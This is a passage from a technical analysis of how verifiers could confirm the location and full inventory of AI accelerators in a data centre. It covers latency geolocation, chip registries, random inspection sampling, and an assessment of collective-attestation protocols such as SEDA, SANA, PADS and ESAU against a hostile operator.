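The second part of the certificate measures distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, $c$. If a *landmark*, a computer at a known location, gets a reply after a round trip of $\rho$ seconds, the machine that replied lies within a distance of

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\kappa c, \qquad \kappa \approx \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A round trip of one millisecond gives a radius of about 100 kilometres. With several landmarks, the machine must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

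Accuracy depends heavily on how close the nearest landmark is. For a machine in Sofia, 30 landmarks replied, but the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The measurements ruled out nine of the eleven cities that Alpay and Alpay list for this test, leaving Sofia and Reykjavik. The B200 run used a larger network of 169 probes. One reported an impossibly fast reply, probably because its registered location was wrong, and a consistency check discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations. For the V100, 167 landmarks gave an error of up to 270 kilometres and also ruled out all eleven.

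A host can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that something near the landmark answered. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is absent from a forbidden region, because a nearby host could have waited before answering. The verifiers need honest landmarks close to where the chip is supposed to be, and they can't measure anything if the operator refuses to answer.

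Delay can't identify the building either. The nearest probe to the B200 had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 kilometres, enough to contain a city and its suburbs. A cautious verifier might drop the two-thirds factor, since signals travel faster through air than through glass, which would increase the radius to 118 kilometres.

Relays are harder to rule out. Alpay and Alpay argue that a nearby machine could relay a challenge or answer it on time, but couldn't reproduce the expected chip's delay table. They report no experiment with a relay. Their design also measures distance separately from identity. The landmarks measure distance by timing replies from the host's network port, while the identity check relies on a full sweep of the GPU's memory, which takes about 2.5 seconds on a B200. Hashing the two records together shows that nobody changed them afterwards,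 but not that the GPU was behind that port. Timing the accelerator's own signed reply to a fresh nonce would be better, although every millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty.

NVIDIA is developing a version based on its own chips' keys. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that this version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, and that researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. They cite an estimate that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also warn that an attacker could take over a landmark or use unusually fast private connections to distort the measurements, and that the method can't locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act,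 which would require location verification for exported AI chips.

### Chips that nobody listed

Even if every accelerator on the list has one key and a matching fingerprint and replies quickly, the operator may have 384 unlisted ones. These answer no challenges and take part in no vote, so agreement among the listed chips provides no information about them.

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. The first is to account for all large-scale use of declared clusters, for example by checking that the listed accelerators didn't train a secret model overnight. The second is to show that no undeclared clusters exist, in known data centres or elsewhere. The 48 missing servers in the example belong to the second task, even though they are in the same building as the rest.

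An operator can choose the easier route. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that a verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. If the verifiers would catch secret work on listed chips 99% of the time but would find a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, a well-informed operator faces about a 20% risk of being caught. The operator might also split a project between the two routes so that neither part looks large. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each task, such as half the overall limit.

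Different outside evidence covers each gap. The following table applies their division to the example cluster, and some entries are inferences:

| Evidence | Secret work on listed chips | Unlisted chips in the known building | Unlisted chips elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | No direct evidence | Can show that chips are missing from the list | Can show that chips are missing, but seldom where they are |
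| Random inspection | Can find signs of it if the chips keep reliable logs | Can find the chips | Works only if inspectors can go there |
| Taps on the building's outside links | Can reveal traffic that the declared work doesn't explain | Might reveal results leaving the building | No evidence |

### Following chips from the factory

Verifiers need a total from outside the agreement protocol, as the splitting argument showed, and sales records can supply one. Suppose the records show that the operator received 16,640 accelerators, and the operator can prove that it scrapped 64. If the list contains 16,384, then 192 are unexplained, enough to fill 24 servers. The verifiers can ask the operator to produce them before starting any search.

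Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners for this purpose in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The directory would begin at the factories, fewer than two dozen of which could make chips at the level of detail needed for efficient AI training in 2023. Each holder would be responsible for the chips until the next one took over, and the directory would list the final buyer's name beside each chip's identifier. Entries would have to change whenever someone resold or destroyed a chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar chain of responsibility with random audits of the register.

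Such records might expose even a secret government project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the alternative, building a secret chip industry, would be very difficult.

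Records are weaker for chips that have already left the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million are truly unaccounted for. That limits how large a hidden cluster could be, but a million chips would still fill 61 clusters the size of the example. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI's separate search for large data centres had located facilities containing only 15% of the chips.

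Paper trails can also be unreliable. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a few large distributors supply many small resellers worldwide, and that documents can be forged. They note that US export filings record cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. They rate document checks alone as having low effectiveness and expect them to work mainly against less sophisticated actors.

If the records leave some chips unaccounted for, the verifiers can look for a data centre that might house them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of their distinctive cooling equipment. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis, whose software missed all four of the smaller facilities in its sample. The example cluster would be above the threshold, but the 384 unlisted accelerators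 would use only about 0.4 megawatts at a separate site, which would be among an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if its owner tried to hide it.

These gaps affect every other safeguard. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring is only as effective as its coverage of the total stock of chips and leaves open how much coverage is possible.

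### What network taps can catch

The traffic-recording device of Cankaya and colleagues, described earlier, relies on network taps on the data centre's outside links. The verifier could later pick a recorded fingerprint and require the operator to supply the original data for checking in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

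The taps are meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the building unnoticed, which works only if physical monitoring ensures that no other cable or transmitter carries data out. They don't prevent the work itself. The proposal doesn't cover undeclared hardware. The taps might still expose an unlisted server in the example building if it sent its results through a tapped link, but not one in another city, because its traffic wouldn't pass through them.

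Taps between the accelerators would come closer to revealing an unlisted chip that had joined the training run. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all this traffic would require new or modified hardware next to the chips. The taps would also need unencrypted traffic or the decryption keys, which would complicate their use with Petrie and Aarne's encrypted clusters.

Power meters offer another rough check. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the 16,000 listed accelerators would draw about 16 megawatts, and the 384 unlisted ones would add 2.4%. A verifier would have to predict the building's normal consumption more precisely than that to notice the difference.

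### Inspecting a random sample

An inspector in the building can find a chip that sends no messages at all. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the installed accelerators is missing from the list, and inspectors choose $k$ accelerators at random. Each choice lands on a listed chip with probability $1-p$, so the chance that at least one of the $k$ is unlisted is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If 1% of the installed chips are unlisted, which is about 164 of the 16,384, then inspecting 300 gives

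$$1-0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

The formula treats each choice as independent, so inspectors who never check the same chip twice do slightly better than it predicts. For a 95% chance of detection, they need about $3/p$ choices, which is 30 if a tenth of the chips are unlisted and 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

The way chips are grouped in servers matters more than the formula suggests. Inspectors could check about 300 accelerators by opening 38 servers. But if the operator's unlisted chips fill whole servers, the eight chips in each server are either all listed or all unlisted, so the inspectors have only 38 independent samples. Their chance of finding an unlisted chip falls to about 32%. Choosing 300 chips individually would mean opening about 280 servers.

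To test completeness, the inspectors must draw from all the positions where an accelerator could be installed, then check whether each chip they find is on the list. Drawing identifiers from the membership list and asking to see those chips tests soundness, but it will never reveal an unlisted chip.

Several published proposals select chips from a list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors who choose chips by their unique identifiers and check them for tampering. Avellar and Grunewald suggest ordering owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, to show that the chips are still in the country. They expect little disruption because data centres already replace failed chips, at about 0.45% a year in one study. At that rate, the example cluster would replace about 74 chips a year, so sending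 away 300 for one inspection would remove as many chips as about four years of replacements. Inspecting them in place seems more practical for a sample that large.

Shavit also samples chips from an ownership directory, but to find secret work on known chips. In his proposal, each chip records fingerprints of the AI model in its memory at random times, on average once every ten days. Inspecting a chip reveals a forbidden training run only if that chip took part in the run and recorded it. Larger runs use more chips, so they are easier to catch. For an owner with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 2,980 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of Google's PaLM language model, but only 771 for a run nearly four times larger. Because several owners could each contribute a few chips to one run, Shavit proposes treating them as a single owner when sampling.

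### Conditions for trusting the sample

Inspectors need more than the serial number on a label to recognise a chip reliably. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men of using non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels to deceive inspectors about equipment the men had already shipped abroad. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works, and they suggest screening chips by serial number, then powering them on and confirming them by attestation. In the example cluster, inspectors could switch on each chosen accelerator, send it a nonce over their own cable and compare its identifier with the current view. A cable from the inspectors' own equipment also makes a relay much harder to hide.

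The operator must not be able to predict the choices or move chips after it learns them. Short notice and a freeze on moving equipment during the visit both help. Without a freeze, the operator could move an unlisted server out of a room before the inspectors arrive and return it after they leave. Spares and machines under repair need their own entries. Otherwise, inspectors will find chips that are off the active list for ordinary reasons, and the verifiers will have to investigate each one.

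Above all, inspectors must be able to sample from every place where chips might be. Suppose the operator keeps half of its 164 unlisted accelerators in the example building and half in a warehouse that the inspectors can't enter. If the inspectors check 300 chips in the building, they have about a 78% chance of finding an unlisted one. If all 164 are in the warehouse, the chance is zero however many chips they check in the building.

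Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem too. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the International Atomic Energy Agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme partly to its early reliance on inspecting particular facilities. The agency later began using a broad range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities. For AI chips, that information could include sales records, satellite images, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers useful against both secret work and hidden clusters. The verifiers may learn of the accelerators in the warehouse only if someone who delivered them or connected the power comes forward.

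## Testing existing group-attestation protocols against these requirements

The four verifiers need to collect and combine up to 16,384 signed reports for every list. Researchers have designed protocols for this since 2015, mostly for small embedded devices such as factory controllers, sensors and drones, under the names *collective attestation* and *swarm attestation*. In most of these designs, the owner is trustworthy and wants to find out whether malware has infected any of the devices, whereas in the example cluster the verifiers suspect the owner.

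### What the formal definitions cover

Ahmadi and colleagues found that designers of these protocols often used the basic terms inconsistently, so they wrote definitions that fit all 40 of the protocols they compared. In each one, a device measures its own software, and the final report labels it healthy if the measurement matches an approved version. The definitions sort protocols by the accuracy, timing and detail of that report:

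- *Weak or strong.* In the weak version, any device that the report lists as healthy really had approved software. The strong version adds that any device listed as unhealthy really did not. A protocol that marks every silent device as unhealthy can meet only the weak version, because a healthy device may have lost its connection.
- *Asynchronous or synchronous.* In the asynchronous version, each device's status was correct at some moment during the interval. In the synchronous version, there was one moment at which every status was correct.
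- *Group or individual.* The report gives either one status for a whole group or a separate status for each device.

If $P$ is the set of devices, $T$ the interval, and $C(p,t)$ means that device $p$'s reported status was correct at time $t$, the two timing conditions are

$$\forall p \in P\ \exists t \in T:\ C(p,t) \quad \text{(asynchronous)}, \qquad \exists t \in T\ \forall p \in P:\ C(p,t) \quad \text{(synchronous)}.$$

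The difference matters because malware can move between devices and never be on a device while that device is measuring itself. Hardware can move too. If each list covered a whole day, a truck could carry a server from one data centre to another, and asynchronous reports from both would correctly include it. Almost all of the 40 protocols are designed only for the asynchronous version, since the synchronous one needs closely matched clocks or special hardware.

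Combining these choices gives eight definitions, and none of them requires completeness. The set $P$ only has to be fixed by the time the protocol finishes, so a report that covers 2,000 servers and omits the other 48 can satisfy even the strictest definition. There is also little evidence that protocols meet these definitions. Most designers support their security claims with proof sketches or informal reasoning, according to Ahmadi and colleagues. They checked one protocol, SIMPLE+, with an automated prover, using a model with two devices and up to two rounds, and found that it met the weak definitions but failed the strong ones.

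### From a single yes or no to a full map

Carpent and colleagues, who designed a pair of protocols called LISA, proposed a scale for how much a report reveals. It has four levels:

- *Binary*: either every device is healthy or at least one is not.
- *Intermediate*: the report gives a result for each group of devices, such as each rack.
- *List*: the report identifies the healthy devices, the unhealthy ones, or both.
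- *Full*: the report lists the devices and also shows how they connect to one another.

A binary report can confirm a membership list the verifier already has, but it can't supply one. Both versions of LISA produce a list, as do most of the 40 protocols. In LISA-α the verifier checks each device's measurement. In LISA-s the devices do the checking, and each waits for reports from the devices below it before sending its own. A full report, which also shows how the devices are connected, would suit an AI cluster best because current GPU tools don't show how one server links to the next. However, Ahmadi and colleagues knew of no protocol that produces one.

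The scale doesn't cover the timing of measurements, which *ERASMUS* (2017) treats as a separate kind of quality. Its devices measure themselves on their own schedule, and the verifier collects the results later. In the combination of ERASMUS and LISA-α that Ahmadi and colleagues describe, a protected random number generator sets the schedule, so that malware can't predict a measurement and delete itself just before. An accelerator that kept a record of these measurements could show what firmware it had been running while a network fault cut it off, although the operator could still refuse to hand the record over.

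Another protocol, SALAD, produces a list from a sample of devices. Each device authenticates its report with a unique key, so an attacker who extracts one key can't forge reports from the others.

### SEDA: adding up a tree

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, in *SEDA* (2015), presented what they believed was the first attestation scheme for large groups of devices. It works in four steps:

1. *Setup.* The owner gives each device a signing key, a certificate for that key and a certificate for its approved software. Neighbouring devices exchange certificates, and each pair agrees on a secret key.
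2. *Building the tree.* The verifier sends a nonce to any device it chooses, which becomes the root. The root sends a session number to its neighbours, and they pass it on. Each device accepts the first neighbour that contacts it as its parent and turns down later requests with the same session number, so nobody counts it twice.
3. *Counting.* Each parent checks its children's software. Each child also reports $\beta$, the number of devices below it that passed, and $\tau$, the number below it that took part.
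4. *Reporting.* The root signs the totals together with the nonce and its own measurement.

If $b_c$ is 1 when child $c$ passes and 0 when it fails, a parent calculates its own totals from those of its children:

$$\beta = \sum_c (b_c + \beta_c), \qquad \tau = \sum_c (1 + \tau_c).$$

The verifier accepts only if the root's report is valid and $\beta = \tau = s - 1$, where $s$ is the number of devices it expects.

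With SEDA running on the example cluster's 2,048 servers, both totals should be 2,047. Suppose server 300 is at the bottom of the tree. If it runs altered software, $\tau$ is still 2,047 but $\beta$ falls to 2,046. If it doesn't answer, its parent sets $\tau_c = -1$, which cancels the 1 in the formula, and both totals are 2,046. The verifier gets a "no" in both cases. Asokan and colleagues consider this acceptable because an unreachable device isn't working correctly either. The totals would help an auditor tell the cases apart but wouldn't identify the server. An optional extension adds the identifiers of devices that fail the software check.

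SEDA's adversary can install malware on any device and alter any message, but can't open the hardware. The scheme also trusts the owner, whose certificates determine which devices and software are genuine. Malware can't change the counts because the counting code runs in protected memory. But *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) points out that one physically captured device in the right position can fake the report for everything beneath it. If the root had eight children with equal branches, capturing one child would let an attacker fake the results of about 256 servers. A captured root could sign any totals, although the verifier can choose a different root each time.

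The tree can break even when every server is honest. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, notes that it isn't fault tolerant. A server that fails after the tree has formed can cut off every server below it, and the example cluster has about six hardware problems a day.

Asokan and colleagues also suggest sampling very large groups. They calculate that in a group of more than 100,000 devices, testing about 9% gives 95% confidence with a margin of one percentage point. The usual survey formula reproduces that figure for 100,000 devices, but for 16,384 accelerators it requires testing about 6,055, or 37%. A one-point margin would still equal about 164 accelerators. The sample also comes from known devices, so it can't reveal unlisted ones.

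### SANA: one signature for many devices

A SEDA parent vouches for its children, so the verifier has to trust every device between itself and the one it is checking. *SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) removed this requirement by having each device sign for itself. The machines in between, called *aggregators*, only combine signatures, which an ordinary router can do without protected hardware.

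The method relies on the fact that multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Device $i$ has a secret number $x_i$ and a public key $pk_i = g^{x_i}$, where $g$ is a fixed public value. To sign a message $M$, it converts the message into a value $H(M)$ and computes $H(M)^{x_i}$. An aggregator multiplies the signatures it receives:

$$\sigma = \prod_i H(M)^{x_i} = H(M)^{\sum_i x_i}.$$

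The verifier uses the product of all the public keys, $apk = g^{\sum_i x_i}$. It then applies a *pairing*, a function $e$ with the property that $e(a^x, b^y) = e(a,b)^{xy}$, and checks whether

$$e(\sigma, g) = e(H(M), apk).$$

If every device has signed, both sides equal $e(H(M), g)^{\sum_i x_i}$. One check therefore confirms every signature, and the combined signature is 32 bytes long no matter how many devices agree.

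The message $M$ includes the nonce and a fingerprint of the approved software. A device with other software signs a measurement of that software instead, and the result identifies both the device and the software. If a device doesn't sign at all, the verifier has to remove its public key from the product before the check. SANA's main protocol assumes no keys are missing, so a single lost reply makes the check fail until the verifier knows which key to remove. For 16,384 accelerators, a record of who signed would take only two kilobytes at one bit per chip.

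SANA (Ambrosin et al.) lists "completeness" among its goals, meaning that every device in a validated result actually reported during that run. For a membership list, this is closer to soundness than to completeness, because a validated result can still leave out devices.

SANA assumes an attacker can infect any device with malware and physically tamper with the aggregators. A tampered aggregator can discard signatures but can't forge them. An attacker who extracts a device's key can sign only for that device.

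The owner, however, has to be honest. It normally generates every device's key, supplies the product of the public keys and chooses the approved software. A hostile owner could keep a copy of each key and produce a perfect result with every device switched off. It could also block the check, because the devices answer a verifier only if it has the owner's signed permission. Ambrosin and colleagues added this requirement to prevent strangers from tying up the devices with repeated requests.

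Anyone with the public keys can check a SANA result, so the four verifiers could check one another's results. Suppose the operator drops server 300's signatures from the first verifier's result and server 12's from the second's. If both verifiers used the same nonce and knew which signatures were missing, they could exchange results and list both servers.

### PADS: merging status vectors

PADS has no tree. Ambrosin and colleagues designed it for drones and other moving devices whose connections change all the time. Every device has a protected clock, and at an agreed but unpredictable moment they all check their own software. Each then starts a *status vector* with two bits for every device in the group:

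- 00 means compromised.
- 10 means healthy.
- 11 means unknown.

At first, a device has only its own status and marks every other device as unknown. It regularly broadcasts its vector to its neighbours, and each neighbour merges the vector with its own by keeping the smaller value in every position. This process is called *minimum consensus*. Suppose servers A and B are healthy and C has altered software:

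| Step | Status of A | Status of B | Status of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first vector | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| A after hearing from B | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| A after hearing from C | 10 | 10 | 00 |

C reports its own failure because malware can't alter the protected code that does the check and sends the vector. Messages can arrive in any order, or more than once, without affecting the result. The verifier can request the result from any healthy device.

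Minimum consensus is not consensus in the sense used so far, because the devices never make a final decision. A device can't determine from its own vector whether more information is on the way. The method also has no defence against a participant that can send false vectors.

It does cope well with a divided network. If an operator blocked messages between two halves of the cluster, each half would report the other as unknown, whereas the chips in the earlier splitting argument signed lists that looked complete. Two verifiers with vectors from different halves could merge them in the usual way. This requires the vector to have a position for every chip, so the verifiers again need a correct total from somewhere else.

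PADS covers malware, interference with messages and infected devices that move out of range, but not physical attacks. In its basic version, all devices authenticate their vectors with the same secret key, so whoever installs that key has to be honest. An attacker who extracts the key from one device can send any vector in any device's name. In the example cluster, the attacker could change "unknown" to "healthy" for a server that had been scrapped, or make every server appear compromised by sending a vector of zeros. Ambrosin and colleagues argue that PADS still has some resilience, because a "compromised" status that honest devices have already spread can't change back to "healthy". That helps against malware, but an operator can invent chips without changing any "compromised" status.

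### ESAU: a proxy that the owner doesn't fully trust

*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for owners who manage their devices through a cloud service. The service builds a tree, sends out the challenges and checks the replies. In the threat model, the service is *honest but curious*, although the title calls it "untrusted". It follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets that would let it impersonate the owner.

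Each device has a separate security chip. The challenge carries two nonces, one that the service creates and one that the owner encrypts so that only the device can read it. The security chip uses the owner's nonce to fingerprint the firmware measurement and includes the fingerprint in the reply that the service checks. The owner can later repeat the calculation to detect whether the service has changed a result.

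This idea could be useful for AI chips, where an appraisal service such as NVIDIA's sits between the accelerator and the people who rely on the result. A verifier could add its own secret value to the challenge so that the service could not invent a reply without the chip. In ESAU, though, the trusted party is the owner, which sets up the security chips and their keys. To use the design unchanged, the verifiers would have to do that setup themselves before the operator received the hardware.

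A parent device waits a limited time for its children's replies, then sends its own without them. The service marks a device "good" if its reply arrives in time and passes the checks, and "bad" otherwise, so a device that doesn't reply apparently gets the same label as one with altered firmware. Parents combine authentication codes with exclusive-or, whose result changes if any one input changes, so one faulty device can spoil the combined code for the whole group. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the invalid report is then difficult to identify.

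### Scores with an honest and a hostile owner

The table scores these designs against the four requirements on a membership list. The scores are inferences, since none of the designs was intended for this use. An honest owner here installs genuine keys and reports the correct number of devices, but machines still fail and messages can get lost. A hostile owner also controls the network and the hosts.

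| Design and owner | Soundness | Completeness | Agreement | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA, honest | Yes, if every device passes; otherwise there is no list | Yes, if every device passes | No: a lost message can change one verifier's answer | Yes, through timeouts |
| SEDA, hostile | No: the owner certifies the devices | No: the owner can understate the total | No | The owner can make every run fail |
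| SANA, honest | Yes | Only if every signature arrives | Only if verifiers pool their results | Yes, if the network works |
| SANA, hostile | No: the owner can copy every key | No: the owner can leave out public keys | No | No: the owner can refuse permission |
| PADS, honest | Yes | Gradually; missing devices stay "unknown" | Gradually, as vectors spread | Yes, if the verifier sets a deadline |
| PADS, hostile | No: the owner may know the shared key | No: the owner can block messages | No: the owner can divide the network | No: the owner can block every query |
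| ESAU, honest | Yes | Only if every reply arrives in time | Not covered: one owner gets the result | Yes, through a time limit |
| ESAU, hostile | No: the owner sets up the keys | No: the owner selects the devices | No: the owner can pass on different results | No: the owner starts each run |

Some of these failures come from who holds the keys, and a designer could correct them. In a modified SANA, the chip maker would certify the keys, sales records would supply the list of expected chips, and the verifiers would authorise their own challenges. The result would be sound, except against relayed challenges and stolen keys, and would identify every expected chip that hadn't signed. The operator could still block any signature.

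But the verifiers could get all of this from ordinary signed reports, which accelerators already produce. SANA's advantage is saving bandwidth. Together, 16,384 separate 32-byte signatures come to about half a megabyte, which takes about 17 seconds to send over the 250-kilobit radio links in SANA's simulations but about four milliseconds over a one-gigabit line. Complete GPU reports are larger, but even at 100 kilobytes each they would take only about 13 seconds on that line. If the verifiers need a list every ten minutes, the bandwidth saved by combining signatures isn't worth the information lost.

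### Why the published timings don't carry over

The published results look impressive, since some of them cover far more devices than the example cluster has. All of the large-scale figures come from simulations:

| Design | Devices | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | Up to 1,000,000 | Time grows with the logarithm of the number of devices in a tree, and in proportion to it in a chain or star | Delays from an 8 MHz processor; 20 milliseconds per link |
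| SANA | 1,000,000 | 2.5 seconds | Delays from embedded processors; 250-kilobit links |
| PADS | 8,196, moving at random | Under 70 seconds until 95% of devices know the status of 95% of those within reach | Average of 50 runs; 250-kilobit radio; a broadcast every half-second |
| ESAU | 100,000 | 3.2 seconds with two children per device, 2.1 with four, 1.7 with eight | Delays from a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer; Wi-Fi |

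ESAU's reported time of 3.2 seconds for a tree of 100,000 devices is hard to reconcile with the 5.3 seconds that Hsu and colleagues report in the same paper for a single path five layers deep. With two children per device, the tree needs about 17 layers, and they don't explain the difference. The PADS figure is also for a list that is well short of complete. A verifier that stopped at 95% of the example cluster would have no information about 819 accelerators.

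Slow processors account for much of the time in these tests. Asokan and colleagues estimate that a single digital signature takes 56.9 seconds on SEDA's 8 MHz device and about a third of a second on a 24 MHz one. SANA's signature takes 2.2 seconds on an embedded processor and 8.1 milliseconds on a small rented cloud server. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) explains that these designs try to use very little hardware because a dedicated security chip would raise the price of a small device. An accelerator already has a protected signing key, and even several security chips would add little to its price.

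A GPU cluster has different sources of delay from the embedded designs, in which each device's protected code runs the protocol itself. An NVIDIA GPU only signs a report, so the host's driver and the appraisal service add delays. Measuring a GPU may also interrupt a training run that involves thousands of others, whereas a sensor that pauses delays only its own work. A designer would have to time these steps on real servers, because timings from an 8 MHz processor don't indicate how long they take.

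The security results carry over even less well. SEDA and PADS exclude physical attacks, which makes sense when the threat is malware arriving over the internet, but an AI developer can work on a server's hardware for months.

### Voting among the devices

Some protocols for embedded devices let the devices check one another. In SADAN, a device that suspects another can ask a randomly chosen jury of devices to check it. If the jury finds the suspect healthy, the accuser becomes a suspect in the next round. This discourages false accusations among devices that fail or catch malware independently. In the example cluster, however, one operator controls the hosts of the accused, the accuser and the whole jury, so they may not fail independently.

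None of the four designs in the tables provides Byzantine group membership or numbered views, and neither does Petrie and Aarne's cluster formation protocol for AI accelerators.
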